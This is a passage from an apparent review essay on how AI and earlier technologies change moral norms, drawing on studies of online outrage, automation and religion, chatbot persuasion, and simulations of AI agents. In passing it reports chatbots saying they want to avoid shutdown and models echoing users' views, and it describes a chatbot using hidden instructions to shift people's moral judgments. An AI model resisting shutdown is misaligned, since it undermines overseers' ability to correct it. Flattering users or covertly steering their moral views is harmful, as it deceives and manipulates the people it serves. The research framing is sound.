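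Both parts of the research cover people who already used a social network. Without comparing users with similar non-users, or the same people before and after joining, they can't show how much Twitter changed a society's norms. They also measure expressions of outrage, which may not match what people feel or believe. The review *Morality in the anthropocene* makes a much stronger claim, comparing the internet's effect on moral psychology to the birth control pill's effect on sex. Brady and colleagues' results support a narrower claim about how people learn to express outrage online.

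Still, expressions can affect norms by changing what people expect from each other. In *Overperception of moral outrage in online social networks*, Brady, Luo and colleagues (2023) asked Twitter users how outraged they had felt when writing a message, then asked other people to judge how outraged the writer had been. The observers consistently overestimated the outrage. In their experiments, this error led people to think that whole groups were angrier and that hostile communication was more normal than they would otherwise have thought. This resembles the pluralistic ignorance that can sustain a practice few people privately support.

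Online outrage may also be a way of enforcing norms in public. Rost, Stahel and Frey (2016), in *Digital Social Norm Enforcement*, analysed 532,197 comments on 1,612 online petitions and found that named commenters were more aggressive than anonymous ones during outbreaks of collective anger. That counts against the common explanation that anonymity causes online aggression, and it makes sense if commenters think they are defending a norm and want others to notice.

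### Automation and religious decline

The research closest to the question about AI concerns religion. *Exposure to automation explains religious declines* (Jackson, Yam and colleagues, 2023) combined an experiment with four studies that followed places or people over time.

| Sample | Measure of exposure | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| 68 countries, 2006–2019 | Number of industrial robots | Importance of religion fell about 3 percent per decade where robots were common, with no clear change where they were rare |
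| 110 US metropolitan areas, 2008–2016 | Growth in industrial robots, 2010–2015 | Importance of religion fell about 3 percent per decade where growth was fast, with no clear change where it was slow |
| 69,021 New Zealanders, 2009–2020 | Importance of programming in a person's occupation | Odds of believing in God were 45 percent lower for each standard deviation of exposure |
| 238 employees of an Indonesian food manufacturer | Reported contact with AI at work | More contact predicted lower religiosity a week later (correlation −0.24) |
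| 1,371 participants in an experiment | Reading about advances in AI instead of science | Religious conviction was 0.71 points lower on a seven-point scale |

The proposed mechanism starts from the practical uses of religion, such as praying for a cure or asking a diviner about the weather, which people need less once a machine can help. Earlier technology also met practical needs without ending religion, but Jackson and colleagues argue that AI differs because people see it as almost supernatural. For example, after a day-long seminar on AI, 76 business executives were more convinced that automation lets humans "break" laws of nature.

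Jackson, Wilbanks and colleagues studied 109 societies in *Supernatural Explanations Across the Globe Are More Common for Natural Than Social Phenomena*. They found that supernatural explanations were common for disease in 92 percent of the societies and for food scarcity in 78 percent, but for murder in only 45 percent and for theft in 18 percent. If religion mostly explains natural misfortunes, then medicine and weather forecasts compete with it where people use it most. But people may also believe that a god sends illness to punish theft, in which case a better explanation of the illness could weaken a moral sanction.

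The country comparison controls for wealth, population, mobile phones and access to electricity, and the results held when the researchers allowed for similarity between nearby countries. The researchers compared trends over 13 years but did not show that countries with many robots had followed the same religious trend as the others before the robots arrived. In the United States, the share of people with no religion had already risen from 3 to 10 percent between 1948 and 2005. It then doubled by 2020, which is consistent with the growth of automation but also with other changes in those years.

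Individualism is one possible explanation. *Generational and Time Period Differences in American Adolescents' Religious Orientation, 1966–2014* reports that American adolescents were less involved in religion when indicators of individualism, such as materialism and positive self-views, were high. This evidence is also correlational. Jackson and colleagues obtained similar results when they controlled for individualism across countries, which counts against this explanation for their international data. Countries may still differ in other ways that affect both religion and automation.

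Causation could also run from religion to automation. In their supplementary surveys, Jackson and colleagues found that religious people view automation less favourably than others, even after controlling for attitudes to science. People in a secular region might therefore welcome robots sooner, and a person losing their faith might be more willing to take a job in computing.

The New Zealand study partly addresses this problem by following individuals. Among 5,542 people who answered at least six surveys, the same person was less likely to believe in God when working in a more programming-intensive job. But the odds ratio was only 0.98, which would lower a 50 percent chance of belief to about 49.5 percent. Most of the large difference between occupations therefore probably reflects who enters them. Programming is also a doubtful measure of exposure to AI, since a web developer in 2010 could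 easily have worked without it.

In Indonesia, the researchers measured AI exposure first and religiosity a week later, and the link remained after they controlled for religiosity in the first survey. Employees with more AI contact scored lower than their earlier answers would predict, but because the two surveys used different questions about religion, the result does not show that anyone's religious commitment fell during that week.

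The experiment comes closest to isolating a cause because it randomly assigned who read about AI. But it had no control group that read about neither AI nor science, so the difference could have arisen because reading about science strengthened faith, rather than because reading about AI weakened it. The science group read about photosynthesis, for example, which a believer may admire as part of creation. This explanation is plausible because the questions asked whether each passage strengthened the reader's religious conviction or made them feel closer to God. Someone who answered "no" after reading about ChatGPT had not necessarily become less religious.

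The first two studies also match the theory poorly. Jackson and colleagues expect automation to have weaker effects when it resembles mechanization, as on a factory assembly line, because it then gives people less reason to think that human powers have grown. Yet they measured automation across countries and cities by counting industrial robots. If those robots did reduce religiosity, they may have done so more through changes in jobs or incomes than through awe at AI.

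The studies provide reasonable evidence that automation is associated with declining religiosity, but weak evidence that AI caused the decline, and even less evidence about moral norms. Someone can stop believing in a watching god and still think theft is wrong. Jackson and colleagues suggest that religion might survive mainly as a source of moral guidance, because people dislike machines making moral decisions.

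### When norms outlast the tool

A norm can persist after people stop using the tool that encouraged it. Few people in rich countries now depend on ploughing, but the descendants of plough users still have less equal gender norms on average. Alesina and colleagues give three possible reasons. Laws on property or parental leave may keep the old norm in place. A country where women stay at home may specialise in industries that employ men, which makes the norm easier to keep. People may also keep following a rule of thumb they learned from their parents because working out a new answer for every situation takes effort.

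To isolate the last reason, the researchers studied the children of immigrants in Europe and the United States. They grew up under the same laws and in the same labour market, but those whose ancestors used the plough still held less egalitarian beliefs, and the women among them worked less. Some of the persistence therefore comes from what families teach.

Persistence also varies between populations. In *Understanding Cultural Persistence and Change* (2021), Giuliano and Nunn measured how much the climate had varied from one generation to the next between 500 and 1900. People whose ancestors lived with more variation consider tradition less important today, and their customs have persisted less. The proposed reason is that parents' habits are a less useful guide when conditions keep changing. This suggests that a long period of rapid technological change could weaken tradition. However,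 the study compared populations shaped by centuries of climate, so it doesn't show how quickly people would respond to a few decades of AI.

Norms can change quickly almost everywhere while old differences between societies persist. In the United States, which was settled largely by descendants of plough users, the labour force participation of women aged 35 to 44 rose from 25 to 46 percent between 1950 and 1970. Yet Alesina and colleagues found a similar gap between countries before and after the upheavals of those decades.

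### Direction, delay and institutions

The direction of a tool's effect depends partly on what it rewards. In Brady and McLoughlin's second experiment, participants who earned more likes for neutral tweets learned to post them. Twitter itself tends to reward outrage. *The Impact of Blame Attribution on Moral Contagion in Controversial Events* cites an earlier finding that each word with both moral and emotional content raised a tweet's expected retweets by about 20 percent.

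The platform does not determine what people are outraged about, since campaigners with opposed moral aims have used the same site and buttons. Brady and colleagues collected tweets by liberals in January 2019, after the Supreme Court allowed a ban on transgender people in the military to take effect, and 53 percent of them expressed outrage. A month later, 23 percent of a sample of tweets by conservatives expressed outrage at the actor Jussie Smollett, whom police accused of staging a hate crime against himself.

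The delay between a technology and the moral change associated with it ranges from a day, for likes and expressions of outrage, to more than half a century, for the first European presses and the Reformation. An observer in 1500 would have seen presses in many cities but no Protestant movement. A long delay also makes a cause harder to identify, because more other conditions have time to change.

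Existing institutions and ways of making a living can cancel or reverse a technology's effect. Plough ancestry had no clear effect on women's work in Mongolia, where even the groups that had adopted the plough got only 6 to 15 percent of their food from farming. In the north-eastern United States, the same division of farm labour that kept women at home elsewhere helped bring them into paid work. Alesina and colleagues note that women's low productivity in agriculture there left them free to take factory jobs when industry arrived.

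## How AI affects the transmission and enforcement of moral norms

A tool's effect depends on what it rewards and on the institutions around it, so a forecast about AI has to specify which parts of moral change AI alters. *Machine Culture* (Brinkmann, Baumann et al., 2023) divides cultural evolution into variation (where new beliefs and practices come from), transmission (how they pass between people) and selection (which of them become more common). It argues that intelligent machines affect all three, and calls culture that machines generate or mediate "machine culture". Moral norms also need enforcement, which depends on how people monitor each other's conduct and how much they need each other's cooperation.

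### Where new norms come from

Machines can find practices that no human tradition contains. AlphaGo Zero, a program for the board game Go, started without any record of human play. In three days it played 4.9 million games against itself, rediscovered human strategies and found better ones.

AI has less room to invent moral norms than to invent strategies for games such as Go. Wins and losses show which Go strategies work, but there is no agreed score for rules about inheritance or loyalty. Language models learn mainly to reproduce human writing, as Brinkmann and colleagues note, so the norms they suggest will probably recombine existing ones. A couple who ask a chatbot how to divide a house among children and stepchildren might get a rule that mixes one country's law with another's custom. AI also creates a need for new norms, for example about whether to tell a widow that a chatbot wrote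 the condolence letter. People may well settle that question among themselves, as they did with unanswered phone calls.

### Learning from a machine

*Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues, 2025) compares large models with writing, print, markets and bureaucracies, which all let people use information that others have gathered. In the paper's example, someone who asks a chatbot for help with a job application is dealing indirectly with thousands of earlier applicants, and with the workers who rated the model's answers during training. Someone who asks a chatbot whether to report a colleague for cheating is likewise dealing indirectly with the people whose writing the model was trained on, and with the workers who rated its answers.

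Farrell and colleagues also argue that large models are not intelligent agents. That claim is less convincing now that people use models to carry out tasks on their behalf, though the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology* (2026) still defends it. Their point about transmission holds whether or not models are intelligent agents.

Unlike a neighbour, an assistant can give the same answer in millions of conversations, which could be enough to spread a new norm. In the formula for conformist copying, suppose an assistant supplies 5 percent of the examples from which people learn and always recommends a norm that nobody follows yet, while everyone else copies with a conformity of D = 0.3. The assistant then acts as a committed minority of 5 percent, just above the tipping point of about 4 percent for this learning rule. Half the population follows the new norm after about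 30 rounds of copying, and eventually everyone does. If the assistant supplied only 3 percent of the examples, the norm would stay rare.

The calculation assumes that people give an AI assistant's example the same weight as a neighbour's, that the assistant never adapts to the user, and that nobody punishes the first people to change. All three assumptions are doubtful for moral norms, and only experiments can show how much moral guidance people take from an AI assistant.

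### Five minutes with a chatbot

In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) ran such an experiment with 53 young adults in Hong Kong. Participants read eight short descriptions of questionable behaviour, such as a judge taking a friend's criminal case or a teacher hitting a sleeping pupil's hand with a ruler. They rated how immoral each behaviour was, from 1 (not immoral at all) to 9 (extremely immoral), and how much punishment it deserved.

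After each rating, participants talked with a chatbot for five minutes and then rated the same behaviour again. In four of the eight conversations, the chatbot discussed the behaviour and had hidden instructions to lower any rating above 5 and raise any below 5. In the other four, the control condition, it chatted about neutral topics such as cats and dogs. Forty-seven participants rated all the behaviours again 14 to 16 days later.

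| Condition | First rating | After the conversation | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot argued for a stricter view (26 people) | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| Chatbot argued for a more lenient view (47 people) | 7.48 | 6.98 | 6.81 |
| Neutral conversation (47 people) | 5.58 | 5.55 | 5.38 |

The chatbot moved people about one and a quarter points on the scale toward the stricter view, and about half a point toward the lenient one. In standard deviations (Cohen's d), the stricter shift was 1.58 immediately and 2.27 after two weeks (the paper's abstract gives 2.07), while the lenient shift was 0.83 immediately and 1.05 after two weeks.

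The immediate effect looks real, but the lasting effect is less certain because of regression to the mean. Someone whose usual view is a 7 may answer 8 one day and 7 the next without any persuasion. The chatbot always argued towards the middle of the scale, so this drift would be counted as successful persuasion. The drift wouldn't show up in the control average in the table, because high ratings moving down and low ratings moving up would cancel out.

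Teng and colleagues therefore split the control ratings into high and low. Neither group changed during the five minutes, which supports the finding of an immediate effect. Over the next two weeks, the high control ratings fell too, while the ratings that the chatbot had already lowered stayed about the same. The researchers take this as evidence that the persuasion lasted. But the gap between the two sets of ratings also narrowed, so the chatbot's lasting effect was smaller than the table suggests. The most informative test would compare the total change, from first rating to last, between persuaded and control ratings that started equally high.

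The results for punishment were mostly null. Participants' punishment ratings moved slightly towards the chatbot's position right after the conversation, but two weeks later they did not differ overall from those in the control condition. However, participants who had heard the case for strictness wanted more punishment at the follow-up, though not immediately after the conversation. A norm depends on what people are prepared to do to those who break it, so a chatbot that changes how people judge an act but not how they respond to it may leave the norm mostly unchanged.

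The study also doesn't show whether the effect depended on talking to a chatbot. Participants in the control condition did not discuss the behaviour with anyone, and five minutes spent discussing it with a friend, or thinking about it alone, might have had a similar effect. Participants rated both chatbots about equally likeable and convincing. Teng and colleagues interpret this as a sign that participants didn't notice the attempt to influence them, but people can like someone even when they notice that person is trying to persuade them.

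Other studies make it more plausible that a chatbot can change minds. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) cites a 2025 study by Salvi and colleagues in which GPT-4 was more persuasive than humans 64.4 percent of the time when it had basic demographic information about the person. It also cites a 2024 study by Costello and colleagues in which short conversations with an AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories by 20 percent on average for at least two months. Teng and colleagues describe a 2026 study in which biased writing assistants shifted users' attitudes on social issues even when researchers had warned them about the bias. These studies mostly concern facts and policies, so they are only indirect evidence about moral norms.

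### Will views converge?

If many people take advice from a few models, their views could become more alike. One technical reason, according to Farrell and colleagues, is that large models are more accurate about situations that are common in their training data than about rare ones. Brinkmann and colleagues add that models poorly represent languages with little training data. When speakers of such a language let a model polish their writing, local distinctions may disappear, perhaps including the words for obligations that larger societies don't recognise.

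Selection by models may reinforce the trend. *In Search of Machine Normativity* (Anagnou and Salge, 2026) describes a 2025 study by Laurito and colleagues in which language models chose between product descriptions, abstracts and film summaries written by humans and by models. The models chose the model-written items more often than human raters did. If employers and shops let models choose for them, people have a reason to write like models.

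But users also select models. Developers train models partly on human ratings of their answers (reinforcement learning from human feedback), which can reward answers that please people. Brinkmann and colleagues report that models tend to repeat users' stated views, and suggest that people may favour machines that tell them agreeable stories, including ones that suit particular religious practices. A model that agrees with both Baptists and atheists does not bring their views closer together.

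Tomašev and colleagues model a related possibility, in which personal assistants hold people to their own past values. Each simulated user's values move towards whatever suits current conditions, but also towards the assistant's picture of the user, which is a running average of the user's earlier values. When conditions change steadily, a single user ends up behind them by

lag = (α + λ) / (λw)

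steps, where α is the strength of the assistant's influence, λ is how quickly it updates its picture, and w is how quickly the user learns from experience. With w = 0.05 and no assistant, the lag is 20 steps. With α and λ both at 0.1, it is 40 steps, and raising α to 0.5 makes it 120. Faster updating helps: with α back at 0.1 and λ at 0.5, the lag is only 24.

The delay follows from the assumption that an assistant always pulls people towards their past. The model also assumes that some set of values suits each situation best, which is hard to apply to a dispute about abortion, for example. Still, it shows that personalised assistants could slow moral change and preserve differences between people, contrary to the worry that AI will make their values converge. The evidence doesn't yet show which tendency is stronger.

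### Who writes the norms that assistants express

A few companies decide how the most popular AI assistants respond to moral questions. Teng and colleagues cite an estimate of 900 million weekly users for OpenAI's ChatGPT. Like a priest or newspaper editor, an assistant passes on norms that someone else wrote, but a company can change its assistant's rules for all these users within days, without persuading any intermediary.

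AI companies set different rules for their models. Ao and Wu (2026), in *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand*, note that OpenAI sets some rules that no customer can override. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, combines fixed prohibitions with behaviour that customers can adjust. Google lets developers change its filters for harassment and hate speech but always blocks certain core harms, and xAI puts more emphasis on user control. These rules mostly concern what a model may do or say, which is narrower than a moral code, although a refusal to write a cruel joke also conveys a view about cruelty.

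Developers have more control over the rules they write than over the norms their models express, because training can produce attitudes that nobody requested. Brinkmann and colleagues cite chatbots that, after training on human feedback, increasingly endorsed strong political views or said they wanted to avoid being shut down. If users picked up such attitudes, their values would drift in a way that nobody intended.

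Farrell and colleagues point out that earlier technologies acquired counterweights, such as editors and libel law for print and deposit insurance for banks, but only after sustained effort by people inside and outside those industries. A developer's power over the norms that AI transmits may be quite different once similar institutions exist for AI.

### Monitoring, delegation and needing other people

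AI can raise the chance of detection, one of the three terms in the condition for obeying a norm. Farrell and colleagues observe that large models let people work with previously unmanageable bodies of text. A company that used to check one customer email in fifty for rudeness or fraud can now check them all. This strengthens the norms the company cares about, which may differ from those its staff care about.

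Machines can also enforce norms on each other. Anagnou and Salge describe simulations by Calvano and colleagues in which pricing programs learned to keep prices above the competitive level and to start a temporary price war to punish any program that undercut the rest. Across 1,000 runs with identical settings, the programs settled on different prices. This is a small example of punishment sustaining an arbitrary and harmful rule that nobody had programmed.

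Delegating tasks to machines may weaken conscience. Ao and Wu summarise experiments by Köbis and colleagues (2025), in which people asked for more dishonesty when they could give a machine a broad goal than when they had to specify each act. Machines also carried out fully unethical instructions much more often than human delegates did. A manager who would never tell an employee to lie might tell a program to maximise sales and not ask how, and better monitoring of employees would do little to prevent this.

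Finally, sanctions work partly because people need each other. In the earlier village example, a thief gained 2 but faced an expected loss of 3. Suppose much of the sanction consists of losing the neighbours' company and advice. If an assistant can replace enough of both to reduce the sanction from 5 to 3, the expected loss falls to 1.8, which is less than the thief's gain. Teng and colleagues note that people increasingly use chatbots for advice and emotional support they once sought from people they trusted. It is not yet clear whether these users care less about their neighbours' disapproval.

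### A moral AI that destroys its own market

In Ao and Wu's model from November 2026, people let AI agents deal with strangers for them. Each side earns 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 5 and the other earns nothing.

Selfish people care only about these payoffs. Conditional cooperators also get satisfaction worth 3 from mutual cooperation, so they prefer to cooperate if they expect the other side to. Nobody can tell which type a stranger is. Without AI, conditional cooperators can sustain cooperation only if they make up at least half the population. At 40 percent, they don't trust strangers enough, so everyone defects and earns 1.

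In one scenario, each person chooses between two AI agents, and the other side can see the choice. The "moral" AI can only cooperate, while the unconstrained AI can also defect. Choosing the moral AI is a credible promise to cooperate, and other conditional cooperators respond by cooperating. Selfish people keep the unconstrained AI and exploit anyone who chose the moral one.

Some conditional cooperators also keep the unconstrained AI, because it lets them cooperate with users of the moral AI and protect themselves from everyone else. When the share x of conditional cooperators in the population is between one sixth and one half, the proportion of them who choose the moral AI is 1 − (1 − x)/(5x).

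| Conditional cooperators in the population | Proportion of them using moral AI | Their average earnings | Selfish people's earnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 70% | 1.31 | 2.12 |
| 30% | 53% | 1.10 | 1.64 |
| 20% | 20% | 0.98 | 1.16 |
| 16.7% | 0% | 1.00 | 1.00 |

At 40 percent, both types earn more than they would without AI, but selfish people gain more. Ao and Wu assume that the type with higher earnings becomes more common over time, so the population moves down the table. As conditional cooperators become scarcer, a promise to cooperate brings fewer cooperative replies and more exploitation, so fewer people make it. The decline stops when one person in six is a conditional cooperator, by which point nobody uses the moral AI and everyone defects again. Without the AI, the share of conditional cooperators would have stayed at 40 percent, because a preference that never affects behaviour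 doesn't affect earnings.

Making the promise less visible protects the cooperators. If people can see a stranger's AI only half the time, the cooperators' decline stops at one in three. A slightly unreliable moral AI, which leaves its user free to defect 10 percent of the time, has the opposite effect. It stays attractive for longer, and the decline continues to about 15.5 percent.

The result changes more fundamentally if either side can refuse to deal after seeing the other's AI. If one refuses, both earn 2. In one stable outcome, everyone uses the moral AI and refuses to deal with anyone who doesn't. Selfish people also use the moral AI because switching to the unconstrained one would reduce their earnings from 3 to 2. Conditional cooperators no longer decline because they now earn as much as selfish people.

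But the right to refuse doesn't guarantee this outcome. With the same payoffs, equilibria in which selfish people earn more also exist whenever conditional cooperators exceed one third of the population. If the payoff from walking away is only 0.5, such equilibria can exist even when conditional cooperators make up just 8.3 percent. The good outcome depends on a shared expectation that people will refuse unconstrained agents, which is itself a norm.

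The model has not been fitted to data, and it makes the strong assumption that moral preferences spread according to earnings. People also learn morals from parents and neighbours, and may punish the selfish in ways the model omits. The model is most useful for identifying what to look for in real markets for AI agents. Refusal, for instance, requires people to know what the other side's agent can do. Ao and Wu mention a technical standard under which agents disclose their provider and capabilities, but the standard doesn't certify that an agent is unable to cheat.

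### Conventions among AI agents

Researchers have also observed AI agents forming conventions without people. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, adapted the naming game that Centola and colleagues had used with people. In each round, software paired agents from a group of 24, all running the same language model, and each agent picked one of ten letters. Both agents gained 100 points if their letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Each agent could see only its own last five rounds.

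The groups agreed on one letter within about 15 rounds per agent with three of the four models, and took longer with the fourth. Some letters won more often than others, even when individual agents had initially shown no preference. This bias emerged from the agents' interactions, so testing one agent at a time would have missed it.

Committed minorities of these agents could also overturn a convention, but they had to make up between 2 and 67 percent of the group, depending on the model and on which letter was already in use. In one case, the group abandoned its convention with no committed agents at all. Centola and colleagues had found a tipping point of about 25 percent among people, so an estimate of the human figure based on these agents could have been too high or too low.

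The experiments provide little evidence about human morals. Ashery and colleagues state that they do not treat the agents as stand-ins for people. No agent could think a letter wrong or resent another for choosing it. Anagnou and Salge add that the experimenters supplied the payoffs, and existing theory already predicts that such payoffs produce conventions. Agents also have habits learned from human text. In a study by Zhu and colleagues, models often abandoned correct answers to agree with a unanimous group, even though the group was only text and could not reward or punish them.

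Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, argue that the conventions LLM agents form in the naming game could reflect training data, since a model may have read about the game. The experimenters respond in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025) that agents still have to adapt to choices that develop during the game. That is a good answer to the charge that the agents merely recited a known result, but it doesn't show that they resemble people.

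Group size is another problem. Anagnou and Salge report a 2026 study by Flint and colleagues, who simulated larger groups from the models' measured choices between two words. Above a threshold size, which ranged from two agents to about ten thousand, every group that reached agreement chose the same word. Human groups often settle on different customs in similar conditions, which a simulation with only one possible outcome can't explain.

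Experiments that mix people with simple programs are more informative about human behaviour. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (Han, Leibo and colleagues, 2026) reviews one in which a few bots that behaved partly at random helped people coordinate. In another, participants who always cooperated sustained cooperation among people who might otherwise have defected. These results suggest that a few persistent agents can affect how people treat each other, at least while the game lasts.

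### Effects in whole populations

Go provides the clearest measured effect of machine culture on a whole community. Brinkmann and colleagues describe research showing that the quality of professional players' decisions hardly improved between 1950 and 2016, then rose sharply after the program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol. As well as copying the program, players began to make moves unlike both its own and those of earlier human players, which counts against the idea that learning from AI always makes people more alike. On Twitter, suggestions about whom to follow disproportionately benefited users who were already popular.

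The shifts in moral judgement were found in 53 people in a laboratory, and the decline of conditional cooperators was derived from equations, so neither is a change in a moral norm. User numbers measure how many people an assistant reaches, but not whether it changes them. The closest research to a population study links automation to religious decline, but it mostly measured industrial robots and computing jobs rather than conversations with AI.

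Studies of how AI assistants affect populations will face a new form of Galton's problem. If people in Brazil and Poland use the same assistant and both become more tolerant of divorce, the two countries are not independent evidence, because one company's training decisions may have affected both. Guilbeault, Srinivasa Desikan and Evans (2026) also note in *Artificial Intelligence and the New Science of Culture* that researchers increasingly use language models to measure a culture while the same kind of model is changing it. A study that tracks moral language in online posts, for example, would have to distinguish changes in people's values from changes in how much of the text was machine-written.

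## How fast values change and how well forecasts have done

A forecast that AI will change moral norms needs a time scale as well as a direction. The historical record of large societies covers thousands of years, while forecasts about AI usually concern the next few decades.

### The slow growth of states

In *The Characteristic Time Scale of Cultural Evolution*, Wand and Hoyer (2022) used Seshat's data to estimate how long societies took to become complex. They aligned the histories of the 23 regions where sociopolitical complexity rose past a threshold, using the time each region crossed it, and fitted one S-shaped curve to all of them. The steep part of the curve lasts about 2,500 years, or about 4,000 with a looser definition of where it starts and ends. When they timed each region separately, the median was 2,100 years.

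The period without a major political break around each crossing averaged only about 500 years, so most regions became complex under a series of different states, often with conquests in between.

Wand and Hoyer's estimate excludes twelve regions that never crossed the threshold, including every region in Oceania. The curve also has limited use for predicting value change, because it measures complexity rather than morals and nobody can place a society on it until that society has crossed the threshold. Fully moralizing religion came on average about 300 years after a similar threshold, but the data provide little evidence of how quickly people changed their minds once a new religion arrived.

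### What surveys measure

Surveys can detect changes in values within a few years. Researchers at the University of Chicago have asked Americans about moral and political issues since 1972 in the General Social Survey (GSS). The share who said that same-sex relations are "not wrong at all" rose from 11 percent in 1973 to 62 percent in 2021.

Strimling, Eriksson and colleagues (2025), in *Global directions of change in moral norms*, estimated how fast views on 33 moral questions changed in 94 societies, using the World Values Survey, which began in 1981, and similar surveys. Acceptance of homosexuality changed fastest. The odds that a person accepted it rose by a factor of 1.9 per decade, which would take a society from 20 percent acceptance to about 32 percent in ten years. The odds of accepting divorce rose by a factor of nearly 1.5 per decade. Views on whether to follow instructions at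 work hardly changed, and acceptance of adultery fell.

The direction of change was similar around the world. When Strimling and colleagues repeatedly split the societies into two random groups, the issues that moved most in one group tended to move most in the other, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.95.

Countries' values can grow apart even while moving in the same direction. If acceptance of divorce rises from 40 to 70 percent in one country and from 20 to 30 percent in another, the gap between them doubles. *Worldwide divergence of values* (Jackson and Medvedev, 2024) compared answers to 40 questions from about 406,000 people in 76 countries between 1981 and 2022, and found that countries diverged on 27 of the questions. The spread between countries grew by 141 percent on homosexuality and by 42 percent on whether children should learn obedience.

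Some countries moved in opposite directions. The share of Australians who called obedience an important quality in a child fell from 39 to 18 percent, while in Pakistan it rose from 32 to 49 percent. The effect of growing wealth also varied. Income per person roughly doubled in both Canada and Hong Kong between 2000 and 2020, but on a scale from 0 to 1, acceptance of homosexuality rose from 0.49 to 0.74 in Canada and only from 0.29 to 0.44 in Hong Kong.

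However, the divergence has slowed. In 33 countries with data from all three decades, values differed more in the 2000s than in the 1990s, but no more in the 2010s than in the 2000s. Neighbouring countries became more alike over the whole period. A forecast that globalization would make everyone's values similar would have been wrong, as would a forecast that the early divergence would continue at the same pace.

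### Why short periods look faster

Cultural change over a few decades looks much faster than change over 2,500 years partly because rates measured over shorter periods tend to be higher. Perreault (2012), in *The Pace of Cultural Evolution*, analysed 573 rates of change in the dimensions of objects such as stone points, pots and longhouses. A typical dimension changed by about 2.2 percent over one year but only about 42 percent over a thousand years. If it had kept growing by 2.2 percent a year, it would have become billions of times larger. Long-term rates are lower because changes reverse and cancel out, and because objects have practical limits, such as how thick a pot can be and still be useful.

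Opinions can behave the same way. Acceptance of same-sex relations in the GSS rose by about one percentage point a year over 48 years, then fell by more than two points a year between 2021 and 2024. A fair test of whether moral change is accelerating must compare periods of equal length, but no survey covers the decades when printing or the plough spread.

### New generations and changed minds

Public opinion can change because people change their minds or because younger generations replace older ones. Suppose a country's adults fall into six age groups of equal size, each spanning ten years. Sex before marriage is accepted by 20 percent of the oldest group and by an average of 50 percent across the other five, so the national figure is 45 percent. Over the next decade the oldest group dies, and a new group comes of age in which 80 percent accept it. The national figure rises to 55 percent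 although nobody has changed their mind. If acceptance among the surviving adults also rises by 6 points, the national figure reaches 60 percent, with 10 points of the increase due to replacement and 5 to changed minds.

Even if everyone in the oldest group rejected a practice and every newcomer accepted it, replacement could raise national acceptance in this example by only 17 points in ten years. Acceptance of same-sex relations in the United States rose by 15 points in eight years, from 42 percent in 2010 to 57 percent in 2018. Replacement alone could have added at most about 13 points in that time, so many Americans probably changed their minds.

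Value change through generational replacement is fairly predictable, because the people who will be adults in ten years are already alive and researchers can ask them what they think. Their views may still change as they age, though. Changes of mind are less predictable, since people who have changed their minds once can do so again. Forecasts of rapid value change through AI mostly have to be forecasts about changes of mind.

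### A tournament for social scientists

The Forecasting Collaborative (2023), in *Insights into the accuracy of social scientists' forecasts of societal change*, ran two tournaments to test how well social scientists predict such changes. In May 2020, 86 teams received 39 months of American data on up to 12 measures, including life satisfaction, political polarization, support for each party, and racial and gender bias. They forecast each measure month by month for the following year. In November 2020, 120 teams, some of them new, used more recent data to forecast the next six months.

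The organisers compared the teams' forecasts with those of 802 members of the public and three simple rules. One rule predicted the historical average, another continued a straight line, and the third was a random walk, which starts from the latest value and adds changes like past ones.

In the first tournament, the scientists were clearly more accurate than all three rules on only one of the 12 measures, explicit bias about gender and careers. In the second, they beat all three on five measures. In the first tournament, they were significantly more accurate than the public on four measures and not reliably different on the other eight.

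About half the teams relied only on theory or intuition, and their forecasts were less accurate than those that used past data. Simple statistical models did better than complex ones. Experience in forecasting competitions helped, and so did having published research on the topic, though only slightly. The teams' confidence was unrelated to their accuracy.

The pandemic made the first tournament unusually hard. Teams had mostly started from the latest figures, and errors were larger for the first six months than for the last six because several measures jumped early and then drifted back towards normal. Such a shock is a fair test for anyone forecasting the effects of AI, which may also disrupt old trends. But half of the measures concerned well-being or party politics, which can swing from month to month, and a one-year forecast is weak evidence about slow changes in moral norms.

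### Forecasts of moral opinion

Moral opinions seem more predictable over longer periods. *Predicting how US public opinion on moral issues will change* (Strimling, Vartanova and Eriksson, 2022) compared three methods. The first predicts no change, and the second continues each opinion's past trend. The third uses the theory that an opinion gains ground if people can defend it by appealing to harm, fairness or liberty, since nearly everyone accepts such arguments, while appeals to authority or purity persuade fewer people. The researchers asked Americans which arguments could support each side of an issue and used the answers to predict how fast opinion would move.

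They first tried the methods on past GSS data, then published forecasts before the 2021 survey's release. The table converts their results into typical errors in percentage points (the square root of the average squared error).

| Forecast | No change | Past trend | Argument theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 to 2018, 63 opinions | 2.9 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 2014 to 2018, 63 opinions | 4.8 | 4.3 | 3.9 |
| 2010 to 2018, 63 opinions | 6.7 | 5.3 | 4.5 |
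| 2018 to 2021, 60 opinions | 5.7 | 5.4 | 5.4 |
| 2018 to 2021, without 14 opinions tied to major events | 4.6 | 4.3 | 4.0 |

In the tests on past data, the forecasts' advantage over predicting no change grows with the length of the forecast, as expected if steady trends gradually outweigh noise. But people judged the arguments years after 2010, when they may already have known which side was winning. The real forecast for 2021 was only slightly better than predicting no change. It got the direction right for 68 percent of opinions and explained 13 percent of the variation in how much they changed.

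Many of the largest errors were in forecasts of opinions about race, the police, and free speech for racists and supporters of a military takeover. The police killing of George Floyd had led to nationwide protests before the 2021 survey began, and a mob attacked the Capitol while interviews were under way. Leaving out those opinions improves the results, but the researchers chose to do so after seeing the data, and a forecaster can't know in advance which issues to leave out.

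The theory can also be wrong for decades. In the worldwide data, the position that immigrants should have the same rights as citizens had one of the largest advantages of the 33 issues, yet Strimling and colleagues found that support for it had fallen.

### Language models as forecasters

Language models are trained on far more text about past social change than any social scientist has read. In *Can Language Models Forecast Human Value Evolution?*, Ghenis (2026) tested whether this helps them forecast people's values, with the idea that AI developers might then consider likely future values as well as present ones. Ghenis gave a model a series of past percentages from the General Social Survey (GSS) and asked it to predict a later one.

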